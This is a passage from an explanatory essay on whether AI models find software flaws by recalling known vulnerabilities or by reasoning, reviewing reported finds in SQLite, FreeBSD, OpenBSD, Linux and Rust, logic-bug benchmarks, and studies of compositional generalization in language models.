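A finder confined to known classes could therefore find nearly all the flaws that get recorded. This supports Rohlf's view that new classes are uncommon. But a new instance of a known class can be hard to find. Rohlf notes in an article for CSET that automated techniques struggle with flaws that involve complex business logic or many changes of state between components. For example, an online shop that lets customers claim a refund twice has a known kind of flaw, but finding it requires understanding how that shop is supposed to work.

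Vulnerability records cover only known flaws, so they can't show how many flaws of still-unknown kinds are in today's software. Format-string flaws, for example, were in widely used programs for years before anyone thought to look for them, and a search in 1995 confined to the known classes would have missed every one. Counting records also gives a discovery like Spectre, which affected most of the world's modern processors, the same weight as a mistake on one small website.

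The baseline for judging AI is the record of human finders, who found most of the flaws behind these statistics. Only a very small share of what they found was new in kind. If 0.15% of the flaws an AI system found belonged to new classes, the chance that its first 1,000 would include none is 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. That chance would fall to 5% after about 2,000 flaws, or after about 150 at the generous rate of 2%. At either rate, someone would have to examine the flaws themselves rather than their labels, because a new kind of flaw would probably be given an existing label.

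## Whether AI systems find flaws by recognition or by reasoning

An AI system could find a flaw of an old class by recognising code that resembles something in its training data, or by working out what the program does and noticing that this differs from what it is supposed to do. Most finds probably involve some of both.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Big Sleep's first real find, in October 2024, was a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite sometimes uses the number −1 as a special marker. One function treated the marker as an ordinary position in a list, and so wrote to memory just before the list began. This type of flaw is old, and the Google team had given Big Sleep recent code changes to start from, but it still had to work out that the marker could reach that function. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before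 it appeared in an official release.

By early 2026 models could choose their own starting points. In a February post, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. The researchers gave the model standard tools but no special instructions for using them. The post describes three of the flaws.

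The first was in Ghostscript, which processes PDF files. The model began with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. That failed, and so did reading the code. The model then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and checked other places that called the same function. One of them lacked the fix. Human researchers do variant analysis the same way, but here the model chose the method itself.

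The model searched OpenSC, a program for smart cards, for functions that programmers often misuse. It found several consecutive calls to a function that joins pieces of text without checking their length. The model could recognize this function as risky, but it also had to establish that the combined text could exceed the space reserved for it.

Finding the flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, took more understanding. The library assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But the compression method keeps a table of repeated sequences and adds an extra code to the output when the table fills up. These codes can make the compressed data larger than the original, so that it overflows the memory set aside for it. Buffer overflows are an old class of flaw, but someone working from a list of classes would not have known to look for this one.

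Anthropic chose these examples to show what models could do that older tools could not. They are good evidence that one model used very different methods, but they can't show how many of the 500 flaws came from each.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave only to selected partners and developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving each copy of the model a program's source code, one file to concentrate on, and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. The researchers did not give the model an earlier flaw as a lead.

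They published the class of four notable finds:

| Program | Class of flaw | Years in the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Missing range check and number overflow, ending in a write through an empty pointer | 27 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Stack-based buffer overflow | 17 |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Out-of-bounds write | 16 |
| A virtual machine monitor, not named | Out-of-bounds write | Not given |

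All these classes are old. The FFmpeg flaw resembles the one in SQLite in that both involve a marker of −1. FFmpeg stores the marker in a form that turns it into 65,535, a number its counter can legitimately reach if a video frame has enough separate pieces. Someone who knew about the SQLite flaw might have thought to check the markers in other programs, but would still have had to discover that FFmpeg's counter could go that high.

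The OpenBSD flaw depended on a combination of mistakes. The code checked one end of an incoming range of numbers but not the other, which was normally harmless. Another part of the code was unsafe only if a number was both below one value and above another, which seemed impossible. But computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large, so a value that the missing check would have rejected could satisfy both conditions. Textbooks cover each of these problems, but the finder had to see how they interacted in this program.

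Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000, and it produced several dozen other findings. Running it that many times makes it more likely that one copy of the model will look in the right place and try the right idea. That copy still needs a correct argument, since an attack based on a wrong one would not have crashed the system.

The table is a poor guide to the classes of flaws that models can find. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because existing tools can confirm them automatically. They also mentioned ways around login checks and weaknesses in cryptography libraries, but gave few details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

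*Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of the possible flaws and confirmed 90.6% of those. The critic Ottenheimer rightly objects to applying that rate to the unchecked ones. The totals also do not separate variants from other flaws.

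The best-known Firefox figures also don't show whether models find flaws by recognition or by reasoning. Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs in the browser, all of them real. Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical post on a security blog, points out that Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws in that test. The research group Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, and the comparison measured only exploitation.

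Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that a later, unreleased model built using flaws in major browsers and operating systems.

### The dispute over FreeBSD

Carlini and colleagues preferred to test Mythos Preview on zero-days because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody knew existed. When the model worked on some older Linux flaws, it did refer to published accounts of how to exploit them. Even with a zero-day, though, the model may have read about a very similar flaw.

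Critics think this happened with the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, which was in code that authenticates requests to a file server. A routine copied part of an incoming message into a 128-byte space on the stack. Other data already took up 32 bytes, which left 96, but the only length check allowed up to 400, so the message could overrun the space by 304 bytes. This is the same class of mistake as reserving space for a twenty-letter name and never checking the length.

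Mythos Preview found the flaw after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, with no human help after the initial request. Anthropic's researchers describe the flaw as relatively simple. They conclude that a model can search at scale, including the files that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before."

However, in 2007 developers had fixed a nearly identical overflow, CVE-2007-3999, in related code belonging to Kerberos, a widely used authentication system. The flyingpenguin blog's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) accepts that the FreeBSD flaw is real, but traces the code to a University of Michigan implementation that had already been patched, and calls the discovery "backlog recall". Ottenheimer, who writes the blog, argues that models in general "find bugs by knowing what the fix looks like", because they train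 on both code and patches.

The 2007 fix shows that the FreeBSD flaw was a variant in the strict sense. The mistake had survived in one copy of the code after someone corrected it in another, as happened with the font code that Apple and Microsoft inherited from Adobe. The fix had been public for more than 18 years, so it was probably in the model's training data, and the model could have found the flaw by recalling the fix.

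But the existence of a predecessor doesn't show that the model used it. Anyone reading the routine could compare 400 with 96 without knowing about Kerberos. Suppose that a model relying on the old fix would find the flaw 90% of the time, and a model working only from the code would find it 60% of the time. Finding the flaw would then raise the odds that the model relied on the old fix by a factor of only 1.5. For a flaw this simple, the two probabilities may be even closer.

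"Recall" also makes the task sound easier than it was. FreeBSD's developers and auditors could have read the same fix during all those years, but finding the flaw still required connecting that fix to a different copy of the code.

A better test would keep the mistake but disguise the code by renaming everything and rearranging the routine. If the model's success rate fell sharply, it had probably been relying on familiar code. Researchers could also plant the same mistake in a new program. A record of the model's work might help too, as it did for Ghostscript, where it showed the model searching for earlier fixes. But a model could draw on what it learned from an old patch without mentioning it.

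The security company AISLE has challenged Anthropic in a different way. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three FreeBSD flaws found with AISLE's own AI system and three credited to Anthropic. AISLE's flaws were a way to inject commands into a settings file, a miscalculated array size and a missing limit on a number. AISLE sells its system, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Anthropic's best model.

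The count is based on public credits. FreeBSD issued eight security advisories in April 2026, of which three credited AISLE and two credited Anthropic. Fort also counts CVE-2026-4747, from March, which brings Anthropic's total to three. But the comparison covers only published flaws, and Anthropic was still reporting others to FreeBSD.

AISLE's discoveries make it harder to argue that only Mythos Preview could do this kind of work. But AISLE found different flaws, so its discoveries aren't evidence that Mythos Preview retrieved CVE-2026-4747. Even if another system found the same flaw, it too might have learned from the 2007 fix, so we still couldn't tell whether recognition or reasoning led to the discovery.

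Flyingpenguin also claims that cheap public models can reproduce Anthropic's showcase results, but much depends on what the experimenter tells them. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), an independent programmer's benchmark, uses nine flaws found by Mythos that probably became public after the tested models' training ended. Several models could identify each flaw when told where to look and what to look for. The programmer chose these nine partly because another model could understand them with that help, so the result doesn't apply to everything Mythos found. But it shows why a model that can explain a flaw on request may still be unable to find it in a large program.

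False alarms can also indicate whether a model is recognising flaws or reasoning about them. A model that only recognises suspicious code should often flag the corrected version too, because a patch may change only a line or two. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent work on similar models, which found that systems that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in already patched code. That looks more like recognition than reasoning. A good test should therefore require the model to show that a flaw is real, not just describe it convincingly.

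### An experiment with logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) comes closer to such a test. A logic bug occurs when a program breaks one of its invariants, the rules it should always obey. Programmers often don't write these rules down. For example, a compression program should always restore the exact file it compressed. If it restores a slightly different file, nothing crashes and no memory error occurs, so ordinary tools have nothing to detect.

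The benchmark has 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nine are from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression program zstd and one from Brotli, another compression program.

1. The model received the code as it was before the fix, but not the fix.
2. In blind trials it received nothing else. In informed trials it also received the invariant that the bug broke.
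3. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs that it thought might trigger a bug.
4. After the run, a grader tried each input on the old and the corrected versions. If the results differed, the model had rediscovered the bug.
5. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted one success as enough.

This system gives no credit for a convincing but mistaken report. The researchers assumed that success meant the model had correctly worked out which invariant the code violated, but an input could trigger the bug by luck.

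The study compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws and investigates them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show step by step that the program obeys its rules, and any step that fails may reveal a bug. LLM-driven symbolic execution pairs the model with an engine that treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would cause each part of the program to run. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them.

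| Method | Blind | Invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading because, as Pogorelec explains, the model found them while reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. The methods that relied most on the model's own analysis did best.

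Supplying the invariant made a large difference, even allowing for the small sample. Code review missed only one bug in the informed trials. At worst, that bug was among the 11 it had found blind, which would mean that with the invariant it found ten new bugs and missed one it had found before. If the invariant made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. But code review's lead over proofs in the blind trials, 11 bugs to eight, could easily be chance.

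This result counts against a narrow version of the process claim, that the model simply matches code to remembered examples of faulty code. If it did, giving it the rule should have helped much less, because the code was the same in both trials. Once the model had the rule, it could nearly always work out how the program broke it and produce an input that demonstrated the violation.

The blind score also rose quickly from model to model. When the researchers tried agentic code review with nine models, Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, rediscovered one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives Opus 5.5 a score of 13. With so few bugs, the gap between 13 and 15 means little, but the rise from one to 15 is too large to be chance.

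### Whether the models remembered the bugs

The fixes for these bugs were public, so some may have been in the training data. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Any bug a model could still describe must have been in its training data. Antipov reports that the newer models recalled some of the bugs.

Newer models usually train on later data, which is more likely to include descriptions of the bugs, so the trend is weaker evidence of better reasoning. But memory could account for the whole rise only if it explained 14 of the 15 bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

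The check may also miss some contamination. A model might fail to describe a bug from memory but recognise the faulty code when shown it, just as people often recognise a face they couldn't describe. A low score would therefore not prove that a model was reasoning.

Memorization is a smaller problem for the comparison between blind and informed trials. Both used the same model, which could use a fully memorized bug without being given the invariant. Such bugs would raise the blind score and make the gap look smaller. But if the model had only partly memorized a bug, the invariant might have helped it recall the rest. If there were many bugs like this, the gap would partly measure recall.

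The models and methods also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark in the old versions of these programs. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed. The other 127 were not, and Anthropic is reporting them to the developers. The models can't have remembered reports of those 127, although some may be variants of bugs they had read about.

### New bugs in Linux and Rust

The researchers also applied the methods to current software. Linux can run small programs inside the kernel through a system called eBPF, but a part of the kernel called the verifier must first check that each one is safe. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 cases where the verifier's logic was unsound, meaning it could accept a program it should reject.

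One of them, CVE-2026-98041, dated from 2020. Antipov explains that the verifier had correctly ruled out zero as the value of a certain memory address, but wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. An address can be non-zero even when those 32 bits, half of its length, are all zeros. The mistake could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, and Linux's developers have patched it.

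The other main target was the Rust compiler, which translates Rust programs into machine code. Programs that avoid features marked "unsafe" are supposed to never touch invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that such programs follow the language's type rules. The attempt produced several dozen counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had wrongly accepted this program since April 2019.

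Carlini, who led this part of the work and isn't a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to check that program before reporting it. Other candidates were still waiting for review in December. Rust's maintainers already knew about this kind of bug and had about 178 similar problems open. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense, since a programmer would have to write code that triggers them.

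In both projects, the model had a known rule to test. The verifier is supposed to reject unsafe programs, and Rust is advertised as memory-safe. These searches therefore resemble the informed trials more than the blind ones, and their success is consistent with the benchmark results.

Code review found two other flaws whose rules were less explicit. A helper program in macOS let any local user take ownership of system files, which Apple attributed to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of events. In Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, an attacker could swap the firmware after the system checked it but before it loaded. Timing flaws, including gaps between checking something and using it, are among the oldest in security. The model had to understand each system to find these flaws, but neither flaw belonged to a new class.

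Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using models to write formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. The work exposed bugs that people had missed for years. A model can take the general strategy for a proof from its training data, but the checker will reject steps that don't fit the particular code.

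### The cost of inferring the rule

The gap between blind and informed trials can be read as the cost of having to infer the rule. Suppose a model finds a bug only if it first identifies the relevant invariant, with probability *r*, and then finds the violation, with probability *c*. Its blind success rate is

*r* × *c*,

while its informed rate is simply *c*. For code review, *c* is 20/21 and *r* × *c* is 11/21, so *r* is 11/20, or 55%. For informal proofs, *r* is 8/21, or 38%. On this reading, Mythos 5 was very good at checking a rule but identified the right one only about half the time or less.

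These figures probably overstate the difficulty of inferring rules. Supplying the broken invariant also reveals that this rule is the broken one and suggests which part of the code to examine. A model working blind might infer the rule but check others instead. A fairer test would supply a list of invariants, most of which the program obeyed. If the score stayed close to 20 or 21, the main difficulty would be inferring the rules. If it fell most of the way back to the blind score, the difficulty would be deciding which rule to check.

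Human reviewers also benefit from being given an invariant, so the gap is not unique to AI. It helps explain the early success of variant analysis, because an old flaw helps a model in much the same way as a supplied invariant. Big Sleep's choice of variant analysis removed much of the work that was still difficult for models in 2026.

Models can do some of that work themselves. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python program and its documentation, infers rules the program should obey, and writes tests to find violations. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system whose model must write down the invariants behind its judgement whenever it judges a piece of code safe. This makes the judgement specific enough to test, and a fuzzer then tries to break the invariants. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found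 between 34% and 370% more bugs than the best existing tools.

It is unclear how far this carries over to unfamiliar software. The manuals, test suites and public discussions of SQLite and zstd contain many of the rules the software is meant to follow, so a model may know those rules from its training data even in a blind trial. Schneier on Security makes the broader point that models do best on material resembling what they trained on. A company's private billing system might depend on rules that only a few employees know. Checking those rules would work in much the same way, but the model would have far less information from which to infer them.

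## Whether models can recombine skills they learned separately

The OpenBSD flaw came from an interaction between familiar mistakes. A model that can identify each kind of mistake could still miss how they combine. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. A model with this ability could solve many problems that aren't variants of anything on record, without inventing new methods.

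### An old test and its limits

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, the best-known test of whether models can recombine skills they learned separately. In SCAN, a model translates commands into sequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) gives an example. During training, the model sees that "jump twice after run" means RUN JUMP JUMP, and that "run and turn left" means RUN LTURN. It must then translate a new command, "jump twice and turn left", as JUMP JUMP LTURN.

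This is easy for anyone who understands the training commands. But neural networks trained on such tasks often did well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones.

Small language models still do poorly on parts of SCAN. Fu and Liu trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on its training commands. The models got 69–79% of answers right when the test put "turn left" into new combinations, but only 12–23% when it required longer action sequences than those in training. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training raised the scores on long sequences by 3 to 12 points and the "turn left" scores by less than 3 points.

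Pretraining makes good scores harder to interpret. A network trained from scratch learns only from the training commands, so researchers know which combinations are new to it. A language model's pretraining data may already include the test combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this form of contamination "combination leakage" in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. The low scores on long sequences are still informative, because leakage would tend to raise them.

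### Counting the combinations

Skill-Mix, a test that Dingli Yu and colleagues published in 2024, asks a model for a short text that displays several randomly chosen skills at once, such as using a metaphor, drawing a logical conclusion and misleading the reader with a false clue. The test avoids leakage because it uses more combinations of skills than anyone could have written down.

With 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of five is

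(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

Covering every set with its own 100-word passage would take about 825 trillion words, and large training datasets contain tens of trillions. A model that succeeds on random sets therefore can't be recalling an example of each one.

The argument needs one correction, because a single passage can cover many sets. A passage that displays ten skills contains 252 different sets of five. If every passage did this and no two passages shared a set, about 3.3 trillion words would be enough to cover every set. Real text covers far fewer sets per word, because common skills appear together repeatedly while most rare combinations never appear. Even if the training text covered one set in ten, the chance that ten random sets were all covered would be one in 10 billion.

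A more serious objection is that related skills may share a template. Someone who can work a metaphor into a paragraph can probably work in a simile the same way. Suppose the 1,000 skills fall into 20 families, each with its own template. Then there are only 42,504 ways to choose five families, allowing repeats, and training text could easily cover those. A model could also write one sentence for each skill and place the sentences side by side, which would produce a new combination of skills but require little ability to combine them.

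Success on random sets therefore rules out recall of particular combinations, but it doesn't show how different the combinations are. In a stricter test, the result of each step becomes the input to the next.

### Learning to join two skills

Models often fail to combine skills when they have only seen them separately. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 older open models examples of two invented symbols. One symbol meant "replace each word with its opposite", and the other meant "swap the two words". The models then had to apply both. Examples that used both symbols helped, but extra examples of each symbol alone usually made the models do worse. The models tended to match the question to whichever kind of example was most common and carry out only that operation.

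Reinforcement learning can change this. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 25 simple operations on strings of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "hello" into "helo". Another adds a reversed copy to the end, so "helo" becomes "helooleh". The order matters, because if the reversed copy is added first, "hello" becomes "helloolleh" and then "heloleh".

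The experiment had four steps.

1. Llama 3.1 8B solved problems with each operation's definition in view.
2. The researchers kept solutions that were correct, deleted the definitions, and trained the model on what remained. The operations had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model had to learn what each one did.
3. Copies of this model practised further, on single operations or on pairs, without seeing the definitions.
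4. The researchers tested them on combinations of operations that they had held out of the practice in step 3.

| Practice in step 3 | One operation | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | about 90% | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Copying correct solutions for pairs | – | 15% | under 3% | – |

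Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations helped the model with longer chains and changed the kind of mistake it made. On problems with three operations, the other models mostly ignored some of the operations or misread their order. The model trained on pairs no longer ignored operations, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single operation wrong.

Accuracy still fell quickly with depth. If a model gets 64% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it gets each operation right about 80% of the time. It would then get 51% right with three operations and 41% with four, well above the actual scores. Part of the difference may be because the strings can grow at each step and become harder to handle.

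The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills but had no reinforcement learning solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on composing string operations, it solved 35%, but only about 6% of four-number puzzles. A model that had practised composing string operations but had never learned basic Countdown skills failed completely. Composing therefore seems to be partly a general skill, but a model also needs the basic skills of the new task.

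Yuan and colleagues found that, on chains of five operations, a model trained with reinforcement learning increased its lead over the model without that training from 4 points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024. This is evidence against critics who argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do in a few of its many attempts. If they were right, the gap should have closed with more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model whose entire pretraining data the researchers knew. After reinforcement learning, that model solved held-out problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts.

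The critics' account fits some tasks. Fu and Liu found that on SCAN and similar tests, reinforcement learning mainly improved the model's first answer and made little difference when it had many tries.

### When practising the parts is not enough

In the 2026 study *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on arithmetic with 11 numbers, written as unfamiliar symbols. In some problems the model has to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it has to find the starting number from the result. A composed problem chains several of these, so that the answer to one part appears in the next.

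The researchers trained two versions of the model on worked examples of the single problems, and gave one of them examples of two-part chains as well. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version given two-part examples improved substantially, while the other did not improve, even though it had the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the results on string operations.

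The same study found a similar limit on choosing between methods. A model shown examples of only forward or only backward reasoning levelled off at 50–60% on harder problems. A model shown both learned which to use for each type of problem and reached at least 95%. Reinforcement learning never produced a method that was missing from the examples.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares practice on parts with practice on whole tasks. The tasks involve structures that programs use to store data. For example, the model might start with the list 1, 2, 3, insert a 4 before the last item, delete the first item, and report the list. One copy of Qwen3 4B practised single operations and another practised sequences of them, for the same number of training steps.

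A copy of the model trained on single operations got better at those but improved little on sequences of them, while a copy trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. As these tasks grew, the first copy's score soon fell to almost zero. The second copy did much better but also declined sharply. The same pattern appeared in a small test with requests that needed several software tools.

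Part of the explanation is that errors add up. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of operations, independently each time, it will fail on 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of 30-step sequences. The other part is that a sequence can lead to situations that rarely occur in practice on single operations, where the error rate may be much higher than 1%. He and colleagues combine the two in a formula. The chance of failing the whole task is at most

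*C* × *e*,

where *e* is the error rate on single operations and *C* measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise in the full task. Even with the best possible coverage, *C* is at least as large as the number of steps. The opposite direction is easier, because the first step of a sequence is itself a single operation. A model that usually gets whole sequences right must usually get that step right too, as long as it can't recover from a mistake there.

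Sun and colleagues also found, using the mathematics benchmark OMEGA, that models' gains on two separate skills seldom carried over to problems that needed both.

### Examples that really require composition

Some practice problems seem to require combining several operations but can be solved with just one. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) shows this with puzzles about coloured grids. The model sees grids before and after a change and has to write a program that makes the change. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally gives the same result as a single rotation. Recolouring and rotating a grid has no such shortcut, because no single operation in the programming language does both.

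Models that practised on examples without shortcuts learned to combine skills. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way found a correct program for 18.3% of new two-step puzzles within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% when it practised on examples with shortcuts. Increasing the number of good examples from zero to 250 raised the score steadily from zero to 33.6%. The successes involved 139 different pairs of operations, so the model had not just memorized a few pairs.

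Reinforcement learning contributed much less here. When the model had previously seen only single steps, it scored 0% on two-step puzzles, and reinforcement learning never produced solutions deeper than the earlier examples had taught. Adding 500 three-step examples raised the score on three-step puzzles from 1.0% to 10.6%, but on four-step puzzles only from 1.4% to 2.4%.

### Longer chains and new arrangements

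Most of these tests make problems harder by adding steps. A model might solve the longer problems by repeating a familiar procedure more times, which is closer to solving a harder problem of a known kind than to recombining skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown to separate repetition from recombination.

Researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form *A*/*B* + *C*, along with the four-number solutions built on it. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, Qwen 2.5 1.5B could solve puzzles of the missing kind. This is good evidence of recombination, because the number of steps stayed the same and only the arrangement was new. But the model sometimes produced such expressions before this training, though very rarely for the right puzzle, so it mainly learned when to use them.

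Park and colleagues also tested longer puzzles. They trained models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers and gave them 32 attempts at each test puzzle. The models solved 94–98% of puzzles with four numbers, 68–75% with five, and 41–45% with six.

The shape of a puzzle's solution, as well as its length, affected how hard it was. For example, 8, 8, 3 and 3 make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3). A model that writes from left to right has to commit to "8 divided by" before it has written the three-number part, 3 − 8/3. When the smallest model used a four-number division of this shape, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the three-number part came first and 88% when each side had two numbers. The largest model had a smaller gap, with 80%, 83% and 91%. Two problems with the same number of familiar parts can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty.

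### Composed problems in ordinary mathematics

Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model has learned, but they don't show whether practice in combining skills helps with ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds composed problems from existing mathematics questions. For example, the first question asks for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. The composed problem calls this sum *X*, defines *Y* as 6 less than *X*, and replaces a number in a second question with *Y*, so the model has to solve the first question to answer the second.

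They trained four models from the Qwen3 family and tested them on ordinary problems, including those from AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 23.3% after training on the original questions and 30.5% after training on composed ones. Starting with single questions, then moving to chains of two and then three, raised this to 37.9%. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, went from 25.2% to 46.4%.

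The gain may come from the difficulty of the composed questions rather than from composition itself. By late in training, the 4B model answered about three quarters of the original questions correctly on every attempt. The algorithm learns from differences between attempts, so the model could no longer learn from those questions. Joining two easy questions makes a harder one, but other hard questions might have worked as well. The amount of data does not explain the 30B model's gain, since that model did just as well when the composed set was no larger than the original. The benefit was also uneven outside mathematics, and the 14B model scored slightly lower on a test of advanced science questions after training on composed problems.

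Xu and colleagues also found that training on ordinary questions can help with composed ones. After this training, a 1.5B model improved by 2.3 points on ordinary questions and 6.6 points on composed versions of them. Ordinary mathematics questions already take several steps, so training on them also trains some composition.

### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest conflict is that the model learned to compose string operations without seeing composed examples beforehand, but needed such examples for the arithmetic chains.

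| Study | Composed examples before reinforcement learning | Practice during reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single operations | Almost no composing |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | Gains up to at least four operations |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Chains of 3–5 parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part chains | Chains of 3–5 parts | Large gain |
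| He and colleagues | None | Sequences of operations | Large gain |

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model sometimes produces, and two-part examples could have raised its starting success rate. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a two-part problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, as in the string experiment, it would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%, of problems. A model that goes straight to long chains might succeed on only one attempt in 1,000. With eight attempts per problem, as in the arithmetic experiment, it would succeed at least once on fewer than 1% of problems and have almost nothing to learn from.

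Exposure during pretraining probably matters too. "None" in the table refers only to the researchers' own examples. The string problems look like ordinary code, where one function often takes another's output as input, and Llama 3.1 8B must have seen this many times. The arithmetic chains had a stranger format, and the model used for them was less than a fifth the size. Running both tasks on both models would help separate these explanations.

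The tasks also differ in how much of the composition they specify. A string problem gives the operations and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. In Countdown and the grid puzzles, the model has to find a suitable combination itself, which is closer to what the discoverers of Spectre had to do. This may also help explain why the grid puzzles were so hard without suitable examples.

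### Software that splits up the task

A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its input, runs its tools and stores its results. The harness can do some of the work of combining skills. In a common design, it adds each step to a record and gives the model the whole record at every step. On a long task, this input eventually looks quite unlike anything the model was trained on.

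*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the Recursive Language Model, a design that avoids this. An example task would be counting how many of 5,000 questions are about places.

1. The harness stores the questions outside the model's input.
2. The model writes a short program that divides them into small batches.
3. The program sends each batch to a separate call of a language model, which labels the questions.
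4. The program adds up the labels.

Each call handles a small, familiar job even though the full task may be new. The researchers call this "locally in-distribution". Earlier methods such as Least-to-Most Prompting also improved performance on longer problems by having a model solve small parts in separate calls, without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model often scored higher during training, but less of its improvement carried over to the long versions. With the harness, its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones. Some of what it learned also transferred between subjects. Training on finding texts with a similar writing style made it better at finding similar mathematics problems, where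 the work can be divided up in the same way.

Transfer was weak when the new tasks did not divide up in the same way. On eight harder benchmarks, practice on the short tasks raised the same model's average with the harness from 15.3 to 22.3, but the model scored 22.6 without the harness. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. It reached 58.5 after the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, work out how to split each kind of task and create matching practice problems. Much of the improvement therefore came from another model's method of splitting the tasks.

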